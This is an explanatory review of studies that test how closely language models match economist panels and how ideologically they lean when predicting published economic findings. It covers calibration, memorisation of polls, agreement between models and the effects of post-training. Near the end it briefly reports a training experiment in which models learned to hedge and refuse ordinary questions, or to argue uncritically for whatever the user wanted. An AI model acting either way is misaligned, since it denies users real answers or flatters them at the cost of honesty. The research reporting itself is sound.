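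An answer counted as an exact match if it was the same as the *modal vote*, the panel's most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest match rate, 64.6%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6%. Grok 4.1 had the lowest, 45.2%, and the others were between 52% and 61%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o scored three points higher than GPT-5.1, and Grok 4.1 scored almost 14 points lower than Grok 4.

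Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the modal vote on 96.6% of propositions, and even Grok 4.1 was within one step on 78.0%. A one-step difference can still matter, because it separates "agree" from "uncertain".

Individual panel members matched the modal vote 52.4% of the time on average, and 13 of the 15 models did better. The test measures how well a respondent predicts the panel's most popular answer, whereas members vote for what they believe, so a higher score doesn't make a model a better economist. If 60% of a panel agrees with a statement, the average member scores 60% on it, while a program that always guesses the most popular answer scores 100%.

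The distribution of answers says more about how the models differ from the panel. Members gave no opinion or abstained 17.9% of the time, an option the models didn't have, so the fair comparison leaves those responses out:

| Answer | Panel, all responses | Panel, opinions only | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
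| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | | |

The models chose "uncertain" about half as often as the economists did. Gürdal and Torul emphasise that the models chose "agree" almost twice as often as the panel, but much of that gap exists because the models avoided "strongly agree". With the two answers combined, the panel agreed 56.5% of the time and the models 60.0%. The models' fewer "uncertain" answers were offset mostly by more disagreement, which made up 27.5% of their answers and 17.9% of the panel's.

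Individual models also varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" to 32.9% of the propositions, more often than the economists did. The figure was 19.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.1% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.7% for Grok 4.1.

#### Do the models hide their convictions?

Gürdal and Torul suspect that post-training taught the models to avoid "strongly agree" and that the models' reasoning is more forceful than their votes. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five possible answers to each proposition. A program then measured how closely each model's reasoning resembled the five samples and turned the similarities into probabilities. On average, this method gave "strongly agree" a probability of 22.3%, although the models almost never voted for it.

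That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A measure that couldn't distinguish the five answers would give each of them 20%, and the actual averages run from 13.9% to 24.2%. The inferred positions also matched the modal vote only 28% to 38% of the time, far less often than the models' votes did. The method may be detecting hidden conviction, or it may be a noisy way to infer a position from two sentences of economics. Running it on the panel members' own comments would help to show which, because the members' votes are public.

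### When the panel is divided

The models matched recent polls less often than old ones. Gürdal and Torul measured error as the average number of steps on the five-point scale between the models' answers and the economists' most common vote. This error rose by 0.007 steps a year. Once they controlled for the spread of the economists' votes and the share voting "uncertain", the rise shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They infer that the models fail on contested questions, where the training text contains no unified view to learn from.

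The trend was tiny, about a tenth of a step over 14 years, and publication year alone explained 0.4% of the variation in error. With every control included, the analysis explained about 12%. Disagreement among economists explains part of the variation in the models' errors, but most of it has some other source. Gürdal and Torul did not measure how much training text exists on each question or how consistent that text is.

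A more basic problem is that the modal vote becomes a worse target as votes spread out. Suppose 40 economists vote on two statements:

| | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that a random member matches the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| Statement 2 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 37.5% |

A model that answered like a randomly chosen member would match the mode half as often on the second statement as on the first, even if it understood both equally well. If one economist moved from "agree" to "uncertain", the mode would change, and every model that had answered "agree" would then count as wrong. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that scoring models against the mode conflates agreeing with the leading view and being correct. It would be fairer to test whether the models' match rate falls further than the members' own on the same questions.

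Sometimes the most common vote isn't the majority's side. Gordon and Dahl describe a question about whether the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least one percent in 2012. On the panel, 41% were uncertain, 37% disagreed and 17% strongly disagreed. Under the exact-match rule, a model that answered "disagree" would be wrong because "uncertain" was the most common vote, even though 54% of the panel disagreed to some degree.

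The economists in this example also had to predict what would happen in 2012, while a model in 2026 may already know. Gürdal and Torul's printed prompt doesn't include the date of the vote. On questions like this one, a model could give an answer that differs from the modal vote because it has better information.

Gordon and Dahl instead merged the two degrees of agreement and the two degrees of disagreement, and counted "no opinion" as uncertain. On this coarser scale, 70% of responses matched the most common answer, and only 6% opposed the consensus. Disagreement was rarest on questions with a large academic literature, where the share of uncertain responses was about 25 percentage points lower than on questions with no literature, and the share opposing the consensus was about 8 points lower. A large literature also gives a model more to learn from, so economists' agreement and models'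 accuracy may rise together because both depend on how much research exists.

The wording of the statements also matters. Since September 2022, polls have used only two words for the size of an effect, "substantial" and "measurable", and the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines both. The published prompt doesn't include the definitions. Even economists who know them can apply them loosely. Chad Syverson agreed that democracies grow substantially faster, but commented that the best estimates suggest a "positive but modest causal effect". Christopher Udry also agreed, commenting that the statement was probably true but hard to know with confidence. A model that votes "agree" matches both economists, even if it then describes the effect as large and well established.

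In the Clark Center's *Inequality and Skills*, 81% of the panel agreed that one of the leading reasons for rising income inequality in the United States was that technological change affected workers differently depending on their skills. In his comment, Acemoglu named three other causes, including trade. The match rate also can't distinguish a model that gives this fuller explanation from one that credits technology alone.

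Propositions about what governments should do are a separate source of error. All 15 models matched the panel less often on these 134 propositions than on the rest, by 2.7 to 15.6 points. Disagreement on them may reflect values more than evidence, and research cannot establish which answer is correct.

#### Remembering the polls

The center's results are public, so a model's training text may have included the votes. Gürdal and Torul checked for this by comparing errors on polls from just before and just after the date when that text ends. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the average error rose by 0.213 steps after that date (*p* = 0.028), as it would if the model had memorised the earlier votes. For Claude 3 Haiku, it barely changed (−0.053, *p* = 0.664).

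These two older models were chosen because enough polls had appeared since their training, and their results point in different directions. The results make memorisation plausible for one of them, but can't show how much it contributes to the newer models' higher match rates, because few polls had appeared after those models' training ended.

### Confidence and calibration

Users need to know when to doubt a model's answer, so it matters whether its confidence falls when the answer is less likely to match the economists' modal vote. Gürdal and Torul treated a confidence score of 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance of a match, and used two standard measures to test how well the scores predicted matches.

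The *expected calibration error* sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total, *a*ₖ is the share of the group's answers that matched, and *c*ₖ is its average confidence. The *Brier score* averages the squared error of each individual answer:

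Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it matched and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better on both.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. Three of the first five and four of the second five match the economists' answers. The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 20 in the second, so its calibration error is 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.265. Its average confidence is 75% and its average match rate is 70%, which makes it look overconfident by only 5 points because the two errors mostly cancel.

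The panel's results look much like this example. The last column below gives the Brier score that each would have earned by stating its own average match rate on every question. For a match rate of *a*, that score is *a*(1 − *a*).

| | Average confidence | Match rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.218 | 0.321 | 0.249 |
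| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.061 | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.101 | 0.247 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 0.206 | 0.270 | 0.229 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 0.232 | 0.300 | 0.245 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.248 |

Of the 15 models, all but Claude 3 Haiku and Grok 4.1 had a lower calibration error than the economists. But all 15 were overconfident on average, and each would have had a better Brier score if it had always stated its overall match rate as its confidence. The match rates weren't available in advance, but the comparison shows how little the models' changes in confidence helped.

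The economists' poor showing is partly an artefact of the scoring rule. Nobody asked panel members how likely their votes were to match the most common answer. Nancy Stokey voted "uncertain" on whether democracies grow faster and gave her confidence as 10, explaining that there were plenty of examples on both sides. In Clark Center's *Piketty on Inequality*, Richard Thaler joked that a bug prevented him from stating he was "100% sure that I don't know". Stokey was sure that the question was open, but the rule treats a vote like hers as a completely certain prediction that "uncertain" would win.

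#### Does confidence fall when economists disagree?

Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023) offer a better standard for panel members in *Are economists overconfident?*, a study of 51 members of the American panel. They call confidence "reflexive" when it rises with the degree of consensus in the discipline and the expert's own knowledge of the subject. The economists did fairly well by that standard, generally reporting less confidence on controversial questions. The main exception was members with consistently free-market or interventionist views, who stayed more confident on questions that divide the two camps, sometimes while giving opposite answers.

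Models' confidence also falls when economists disagree, but often only slightly. When the standard deviation of the economists' votes rises by half a step, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence falls by about 12 percentage points and Grok 4.1's by about 3.5. Grok 4.1's confidence averages 84%, so it remains high even when the panel is badly split.

Some models barely used the ten-point confidence scale, and a user can't learn much from scores that are nearly all 8. Gürdal and Torul measured the variety of scores by their entropy, which is highest when a model uses all ten values equally often. The economists' entropy was 3.17 bits, equivalent to using about nine values equally, while Claude 3 Haiku's was 1.07 bits, equivalent to using about two.

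Yet some models' confidence scores were most informative on the propositions that economists disputed most. Gürdal and Torul divided the propositions into thirds by the spread of the economists' votes. In the most disputed third, a ten-point rise in stated confidence was associated with a match rate about 16 points higher for Grok 4, 12 for GPT-4o and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the match rate barely rose. In the least disputed third, most models' confidence carried little information, perhaps because most of their misses were arbitrary choices between neighbouring answers.

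Gürdal and Torul find low overall calibration errors but still warn about overconfidence. They explain this by saying that the models are well calibrated on settled questions and badly calibrated on contested ones. This may well be right, since in a few clusters of questions the models matched the economists less than 40% of the time and still reported high confidence. But the explanation is only partly tested, because for the three groups they report how confidence tracks success, not the calibration error itself.

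The models' confidence scores also seem unrelated to their reasoning. For 12 of the 15 models, stated confidence had no significant correlation with how ambiguous the written justification was. Ambiguity was measured with the same similarity method used to estimate hidden conviction, so the lack of correlation could reflect noise in the measure as well as a fault in the models.

### Models agree with one another

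Someone who doubts one model's answer might ask two more for a second opinion. On economic questions, the answers will usually be the same. Gürdal and Torul compared every pair of models, and every pair of economists who had voted on at least 100 of the same propositions:

| How often two voters gave the same answer | Pairs of models | Pairs of economists |
|---|---|---|
| All propositions | 69.4% | 39.1% |
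| Least disputed third | 79.6% | 46.5% |
| Most disputed third | 61.0% | 31.2% |

Models from the same company agreed 70.8% of the time and models from different companies 69.2%, so switching provider makes almost no difference.

Models agree with each other more often than economists do partly because they use fewer of the available answers, which makes chance matches more common. If two models picked answers at random in the average proportions given earlier, they would agree about 44% of the time, while two economists would agree about 28%. After chance matches are subtracted, the models reached roughly 46% of the remaining possible agreement and the economists 16%, so the models still look much more alike.

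Temperature zero also makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models each assign 50% to "agree", 30% to "uncertain" and 20% to "disagree". At temperature zero, both always answer "agree". If each drew its answer at random from those probabilities, as a chat assistant may do, they would give the same answer only 38% of the time. The experiment therefore compared the models' most probable answers with individual economists' votes, and it can't show how much the answers users see vary.

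Models might also agree because the evidence is good, but that explanation is less convincing for the most disputed third of questions, where the evidence has not led economists to agree. The correlation between two models' votes averaged 0.65. If their errors were equally correlated, the formula for effective opinions would make even a large number of models worth only about one and a half independent ones. This is only an illustration, because the 0.65 measures correlation between votes, not errors.

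An earlier experiment suggests that models also give weight to similar factors. Chupilkin's *Left Leaning Models* (2025) had five models rate a fiscal stimulus under different economic conditions, with 12,800 runs for each. All five responded most strongly to unemployment, although their average approval of the policy varied considerably. Models can therefore have similar priorities and still reach different verdicts, which a single vote on a five-point scale could easily hide.

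### Laureates and elite departments

To test for an effect of prestige, Gürdal and Torul examined which economists the models agreed with. They compared economists who had voted on the same proposition, so differences between propositions can't explain the results. They looked at Nobel laureates and at two groups of institutions that economists have long treated as rival schools. The "saltwater" group (here Harvard, MIT and Berkeley) has a reputation for favouring government intervention, and the "freshwater" group (here Chicago and the Hoover Institution) for favouring markets.

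The table shows how much more likely, in percentage points, a model's vote was to match that of a member of each group. The baseline is panel members who were neither laureates nor affiliated with either school. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Nobel laureates | Saltwater | Freshwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84* | 1.89* | 1.80* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 1.85* | 3.78* |
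| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.90* | 1.33* | 1.61* |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.95* | 0.49 | 1.77* |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.07* | 1.04* | 2.24* |

The premium for laureates ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 points across the 15 models and was significant for 13 of them. Gürdal and Torul read this as a sign that training text gives extra weight to the profession's most prominent members. They also describe a "Freshwater bias" towards market-oriented economists.

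The second label is misleading, because four of the five models in the table also agreed significantly more with Saltwater economists. For GPT-5.2 the two premiums are nearly equal. Assuming the estimates are independent, only Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap between the two schools is more than twice its standard error. A fairer summary is that models agree slightly more with economists at either group of famous departments than with the rest of an elite panel, and that the Freshwater premium is larger for some models.

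All these effects are small. A two-point premium means two extra matches in every hundred votes, and it can arise even if the models do not favour famous economists. If laureates tend to vote with the majority, any model that predicts the majority will match them more often. The votes of eight of the 15 models correlated most closely with those of the same panel member, Raj Chetty, but this may mean only that his votes are usually close to the centre.

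Abstentions may also contribute to the premium. The analysis covers all 45,983 responses, including those without an opinion, which a model can't match. If it counts these as mismatches, models will seem to favour economists who abstain less. Gordon and Dahl found that younger members were less willing to express an opinion, and few Nobel laureates are young. Dropping the abstentions and controlling for how often each economist votes with the majority would show how much of the premium remains.

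Panel members' confidence had a much larger effect. For each extra point of confidence that a member reported, models were 1.85 percentage points less likely to match that member's vote, a difference of more than 9 points between a member who reports 5 and one who reports 10. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the most confident members are often contrarians. But confident members also tend to choose "strongly agree", which the models almost never do. In the poll on democracy and growth, the six who strongly agreed had an average confidence of 7.8, compared with 5.4 for the 30 who agreed. Those six held the majority's view more firmly, yet a model voting "agree" would not have matched any of them.

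All 15 models matched American economists more often than European ones. Among the five models in the table, the largest gap was 3.2 points. But Gürdal and Torul count only one proposition that went to both panels, so the gap may reflect different questions as much as a bias toward American economists.

Gürdal and Torul's evidence on ideology is mixed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate Acemoglu, the market-oriented economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, and Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley. On the 346 propositions where the imitations of Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly differed, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to Acemoglu's. This result contrasts with the larger Freshwater premium in the votes, and it relies on one model's impression of three economists and on the noisy similarity measure. Gordon and Dahl, using only real votes, found no tendency for members of the same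 department to agree, so an economist's department may be a poor guide to ideology.

### Economists outside the panel

Even a perfect match rate would only show that a model reproduces the views of a few dozen professors at famous universities. The panel that voted on institutions includes Acemoglu and Glaeser but not David Albouy, whose criticism of the death rates persuaded half of the specialists in Buchner and colleagues' survey. If his view had disappeared from models' answers, this test would not detect it.

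Economists with less standing sometimes hold different views from leading economists. In PhD Consensus Survey's *Inequality*, doctoral students voted on a statement that the American panel had considered in February 2020, that the richest Americans' growing share of income and wealth seriously threatens capitalism. The panel agreed by 62% to 12%, and the students by only 46% to 30%. A model that answers only "agree" matches the most common view in both groups but omits that the dissenting share was more than twice as large among the students.

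The same project found other gaps. In *Natural Experiments*, a third of the students strongly agreed that researchers often look for good answers instead of good questions, compared with 4% of the panel. The PhD Consensus Survey also found that 30% of students disagreed with each of two statements about inflation, compared with 12% and 9% of a panel of macroeconomists. Students who choose to answer a survey may not represent all students, and some of them know less than the panelists. Students and panelists also broadly agreed that inequality damages poor children's prospects and gives the wealthy more political power. These surveys suggest that opinion outside the panel can differ from opinion within it, but they don't show how often it does.

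The panelists may also share a political outlook. Bryan Caplan, an economist who writes the blog Bet On It, objected in *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* that the panel's votes on the 2009 fiscal stimulus looked like those of a group of non-experts with two Democrats for every Republican. In an older survey, though, he found that economists still shared distinctive views after he controlled for party and ideology. If he is right about the stimulus, then scoring a model against the modal vote gives it credit, on some questions, for sharing the panel's politics.

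The Clark Center's *On Economics and Dentistry* says the polls are meant to show where experts have a settled view and where the best answer is that they don't know. A test that reduces each poll to one winning answer discards the second kind of information. Asking models to predict the full distribution of votes and scoring how close they come would be more informative, since a model could then get credit for predicting that the panel split 15 to 14 to 11.

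### Newer models and related tests

No direct replication of *Silicon Experts* seems to have appeared, and developers have since released several newer generations of models. Other studies compare models with different groups of people or different professional judgements. They can show whether models still give a narrower range of answers than people do, but they can't confirm the match rates or the premium for laureates.

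Ganum and Atashbar (2026) asked several GPT models to assess how well the International Monetary Fund's reports on member countries covered financial issues, and compared the results with economists' assessments. On the 2024 reports, advanced models agreed with the economists on 76% to 81% of yes-or-no questions. Their ratings were higher than the economists' and varied less. These match rates are hard to compare with the lower ones in *Silicon Experts*, because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers and the models were given the reports to read.

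Better prompts may not fix the narrow range. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement* (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict how 340 members of the public had answered two survey questions. A simple statistical model using six personal characteristics beat the language models in four of six comparisons. Prompt changes that helped the language models match individuals could also make their predicted spread of opinion less accurate. Similarly, tuning a model to match the modal economist more often could make it worse at representing disagreement among economists.

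None of these tests measures whether the answers are true. *Silicon Experts* scores models against a vote, while benchmarks such as *EconCausal* (2025) score them against published findings.

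## Which predictions models favour when economic theories conflict

A model that sides with leading economists may be deferring to them, or it may share their politics. To tell which, a test needs questions on which political camps expect different answers, and a record of what researchers found. The minimum wage is a standard example. People who trust markets expect a higher minimum to reduce employment because labour becomes more expensive, while people who favour government intervention expect employment to stay steady because workers have more to spend or find jobs that suit them better. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected about a thousand findings on such questions and tested whether 20 models predict findings that match one camp's expectations more accurately than findings that match the other's.

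### How the test works

The findings come from *EconCausal*, a benchmark of 10,490 cause-and-effect results from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each entry describes a cause, an outcome and a setting, and records the sign of the effect in the authors' preferred result: positive, negative, not significant or mixed. A model receives the cause, outcome and setting and has to predict the sign.

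Lee and colleagues asked four language models which sign people with intervention-oriented and market-oriented views would each expect, without showing the models the published result. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about a tenth of the total. The published sign matched the intervention-oriented view in 507 cases ("intervention findings" below), the market-oriented view in 371 ("market findings"), and neither in 178. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications and accepted 94% and 98%.

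Lee and colleagues then used two measures:

accuracy gap = accuracy on intervention findings − accuracy on market findings

directional error score = 100 × (intervention-leaning errors − market-leaning errors) ÷ all errors

An error leans towards intervention when the model wrongly predicts the sign that the intervention view expects. Suppose a model answers questions about 60 intervention findings and 40 market findings. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%), so its accuracy gap is +15 points. Of its 31 errors, 14 are on market findings where it predicted the intervention sign, and 9 are on intervention findings where it predicted the market sign. In the other 8, it predicted no effect or a mixed one. The directional error score is 100 × (14 − 9)/31, or about +16.

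A neutral model would tend to score below zero, because a model can make market-leaning errors only on intervention findings, and the benchmark has more of those. If a model were wrong equally often on both kinds of finding and always chose the rival sign when wrong, its score would be 100 × (371 − 507)/878, or −15.5. If it chose the rival sign in only two-thirds of its errors, the score would be about −10. A score slightly above zero is therefore stronger evidence of a lean towards intervention than it looks.

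### Which findings the models predicted

All 20 models were less accurate on the contested findings than on the rest. The 13 closed-source models averaged 60.8% on contested findings and 74.5% on the others, and the seven open-source models averaged 51.7% and 63.8%. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate on intervention findings than on market findings. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed-source models and 14.2 for open-source ones.

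| Model | Intervention findings | Market findings | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 | +10.7 |
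| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Closed-source average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open-source average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

The three exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their gaps favour market findings, but with this many questions the standard error of a gap is about 3 points, so even Opus's gap of −3.3 could easily be chance. Opus's error score of −10.2 is also about what an even-handed model would get. All three are best described as having no measurable lean.

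Lee and colleagues found that earlier releases cluster on the intervention side and the latest ones move towards the market side. Most of the newer models' improvement came on market findings. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose by 7 points on intervention findings and by more than 17 on market findings. Opus 4.6 was no better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on intervention findings but 16 points better on market findings. The trend doesn't hold for every company, since GPT-5.2, also a recent release, still had a gap of 10 points between the two kinds of findings.

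The gap also varied by subject. It was 20.2 points for findings about health care and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade, which had fewer than 40 findings.

Market findings might simply be harder to predict. To check this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then paired intervention and market findings that had the same theme and rating. With 352 findings on each side, the average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models favoured intervention findings. The number of models with a positive directional error score rose from 15 to 18, as expected once the two groups were the same size. But GPT-5-mini was one of the 20 models under test, and it saw the published sign when it rated each finding. If market findings are difficult in some way that model ratings don't capture, the matching wouldn't correct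 for it.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. In a rerun with 16 of the models, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed-source models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open-source ones. Showing a model one example of a published finding, of either political leaning, didn't reliably close the gap either.

### Guessing in proportion to the literature

Intervention findings make up 57.7% of the 878 findings that match either view. When models predicted one of the two competing signs, they chose the intervention sign 59.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues note that these figures are close, which is important for interpreting the gap.

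Suppose a model has learned the published sign for 40% of the findings, answers "no effect" or "mixed" to 10%, and guesses between the two competing signs for the other 50%. If it guesses each sign in proportion to its overall frequency, it picks the intervention sign 57.7% of the time. It scores 40 + 50 × 0.577 = 68.9% on intervention findings and 40 + 50 × 0.423 = 61.2% on market findings. This 7.7-point gap comes only from guessing the more common sign more often. If the model picked the intervention sign 60.5% of the time, it would score 70.3% and 59.8%, which are the actual averages across the 20 models.

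The 40-10-50 split is an assumption, and real models vary. Under that split, though, guessing in line with the literature could produce about three-quarters of the average gap, and a small extra tilt would be enough to produce the rest. Such guessing may also explain part of the trend in newer models, because a model that knows more answers guesses less often, so its gap shrinks even if its guesses are as lopsided as before. Neither the paper's difficulty matching nor its regressions rule this out. The regressions adjust for whether an effect was positive or negative, but not for how often the journals' results suit each outlook.

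No model was given the benchmark's proportions in advance, so it would have had to learn them from economic writing in general. That would be a form of deference to the published record rather than to a famous name. The models' apparent political lean may therefore be partly deference to a literature in which intervention findings are somewhat more common.

Findings that interventions work as their supporters expect are more common, perhaps because interventions often do work that way. Economists may also choose to study the cases where they do, or journals may prefer those results. Lee and colleagues accept that such selection could skew the benchmark. The earlier evidence showed that economists' political leanings are correlated with some of their estimates.

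#### The answer key

The benchmark marks a prediction as correct if it matches the result one paper's authors preferred. It draws only on working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in the five most prestigious economics journals or the top three in finance. A model that always agreed with those journals would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect excessive deference to them. If a top journal published a mistaken finding, a model that predicted the true effect would lose a mark.

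The reported effect of a cause can also differ between settings. *EconCausal* includes 415 pairs of papers that study the same or a closely related cause and outcome in different settings. The reported signs differ in 124 pairs, and in 50 of those one paper reports a positive effect and the other a negative one. Both papers can be right, since a policy may work in one country and fail in another, but neither sign is then an answer to the general question a user is likely to ask.

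The models handled such pairs badly. Given only a description of the setting, they predicted the sign correctly for 55.8% of the findings in these 124 pairs. Their accuracy fell to 44.3% when they also saw the conflicting result from the related paper, mostly because they copied it. Where the two papers agreed, seeing the related paper's result raised accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. Models evidently give weight to a published result from elsewhere, even when it doesn't apply to the new setting.

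The models are much worse at predicting that a study found no significant effect. Their accuracy in such cases was only 19% across the benchmark's tasks. Judging by the averages that Lee and colleagues report, closed-source models also correctly predicted only about a fifth of the 178 contested findings that fit neither political view, and open-source models about a tenth. On politically disputed questions, the models' main fault may be expecting a clear effect in one direction or the other when the study found neither.

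The prestige of individual papers seems to matter less. Closed-source models could identify the source paper for about 23% of the questions, but neither identifying the paper nor its citation count was robustly related to answering correctly. All the papers came from elite journals, though, so the benchmark has no obscure work for comparison.

A fairer test of political lean would ask a panel of economists to predict the same findings. Three economists answered a few questions from *EconCausal* and predicted signs less accurately than the models did. Nobody has tested whether economists show the same gap between intervention and market findings. If they do, the models may have learned economists' expectations along with their results.

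### Base models and assistants

If a lean comes from the literature, it should already appear in base models. Lee and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Accuracy on contested findings | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B, base | 44.3% | +11.5 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B, assistant | 52.2% | +16.4 | +9.6 |
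| Qwen 3 8B, base | 46.3% | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B, assistant | 57.5% | +20.3 | +16.9 |

The gap already existed in the base models, and it widened with post-training even though accuracy improved. If post-training had only taught the models more answers, they would have guessed less and the gap would have shrunk. It must have changed something else, perhaps by tilting the guesses further or by making the models more likely to commit to a direction. But this evidence comes from two sizes of one company's model, and post-trained Claude and Gemini models showed no gap.

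A larger body of work on political opinions also finds some lean before post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the training text for three families of open models. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the text for base models, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in two post-training datasets. Most documents were not political. Across eight policy issues, the stance of the training text correlated at 0.88 with the stance of the models, and most of the base models already showed this match. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the documents caused the opinions.

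Researchers disagree about the political leanings of base models, partly because these models often answer questions incoherently. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tried four methods. On standard political quizzes, base models scored near the centre. Their policy recommendations, their choice of partisan phrases and their tone towards politicians all leaned slightly left. Assistants leaned further left on all four.

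Post-training methods also vary, and their effects are hard to predict. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) studied a different bias, whether models doubt a social media post more when its author has a low-status job. One openly published training recipe slightly increased this bias in the Llama 3.1 base model, while Meta's own post-training did not. The effect was under one percentage point, but the comparison shows that two developers can start from the same model and end up with different biases.

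A small amount of further training on economics can shift a model's politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, factually defensible answers that favoured free markets in one version and the left in another. The resulting models also moved right or left on subjects absent from the training, such as criminal justice and the environment. Putting a few of the same answers in the prompt moved the model in the same direction, but usually less far.

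#### Does training for truth cause the lean?

Developers who want truthful models might produce left-leaning ones by accident. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with *reward models*, programs that score possible answers during post-training so that the assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. They trained small reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements about subjects such as school science and everyday facts, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same political topic.

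Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the difference was usually bigger in larger models. The pattern was strong for climate, energy and labour unions but reversed for taxation, so the direction of the lean differed even between economic subjects.

Political content in the datasets didn't explain the political lean well, since it made up no more than about 2% of any dataset and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. A much simpler program that learned only short word sequences showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, so style alone couldn't explain most of the effect. They left the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have written more convincingly for one side.

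*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) went further and argued that developers can't align a model without producing a left lean. The results for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash count against this, at least for predictions about economic effects.

More recent work tries to remove the lean through training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for treating matched prompts from opposing sides alike. It combines rewards for even tone and equal helpfulness because each caused problems alone. Rewarding only tone taught the model to hedge, refuse and present both sides instead of answering, while it learned to argue uncritically for whatever the user wanted when only helpfulness was rewarded. Treating two political sides equally still doesn't ensure that an answer reflects the evidence, which may favour one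 of them.

### Why measures of political lean disagree

Lee and colleagues measured predictions, while Chupilkin's *Left Leaning Models* measured priorities. In its main experiment, GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker and rated five kinds of economic policy from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). The prompts covered every combination of forecasts for seven outcomes, making 640 scenarios, and the model rated each one 100 times.

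| Forecast | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More pollution and carbon emissions | −14.5 |
| Gini coefficient rises by 2 points instead of falling by 2 | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Public debt of 90% of GDP instead of under 60% | −9.0 |
| Inflation of 5% instead of about 2% | −7.1 |
| Growth rises by 2 percentage points instead of 0.5 | +2.9 |

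Chupilkin concludes that the model leans left because it gives more weight to jobs, equality and the environment than to growth, debt and inflation. That ranking depends on the sizes of the forecast differences chosen for the experiment. Growth rose in both versions of the forecast, and the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, whereas the two inequality forecasts were four Gini points apart. A forecast of recession might have changed the rating far more. The model also weighted outcomes differently depending on the policy. High inflation lowered the rating of a monetary policy by about 13 points, but those of other policies by only 5 or 6.

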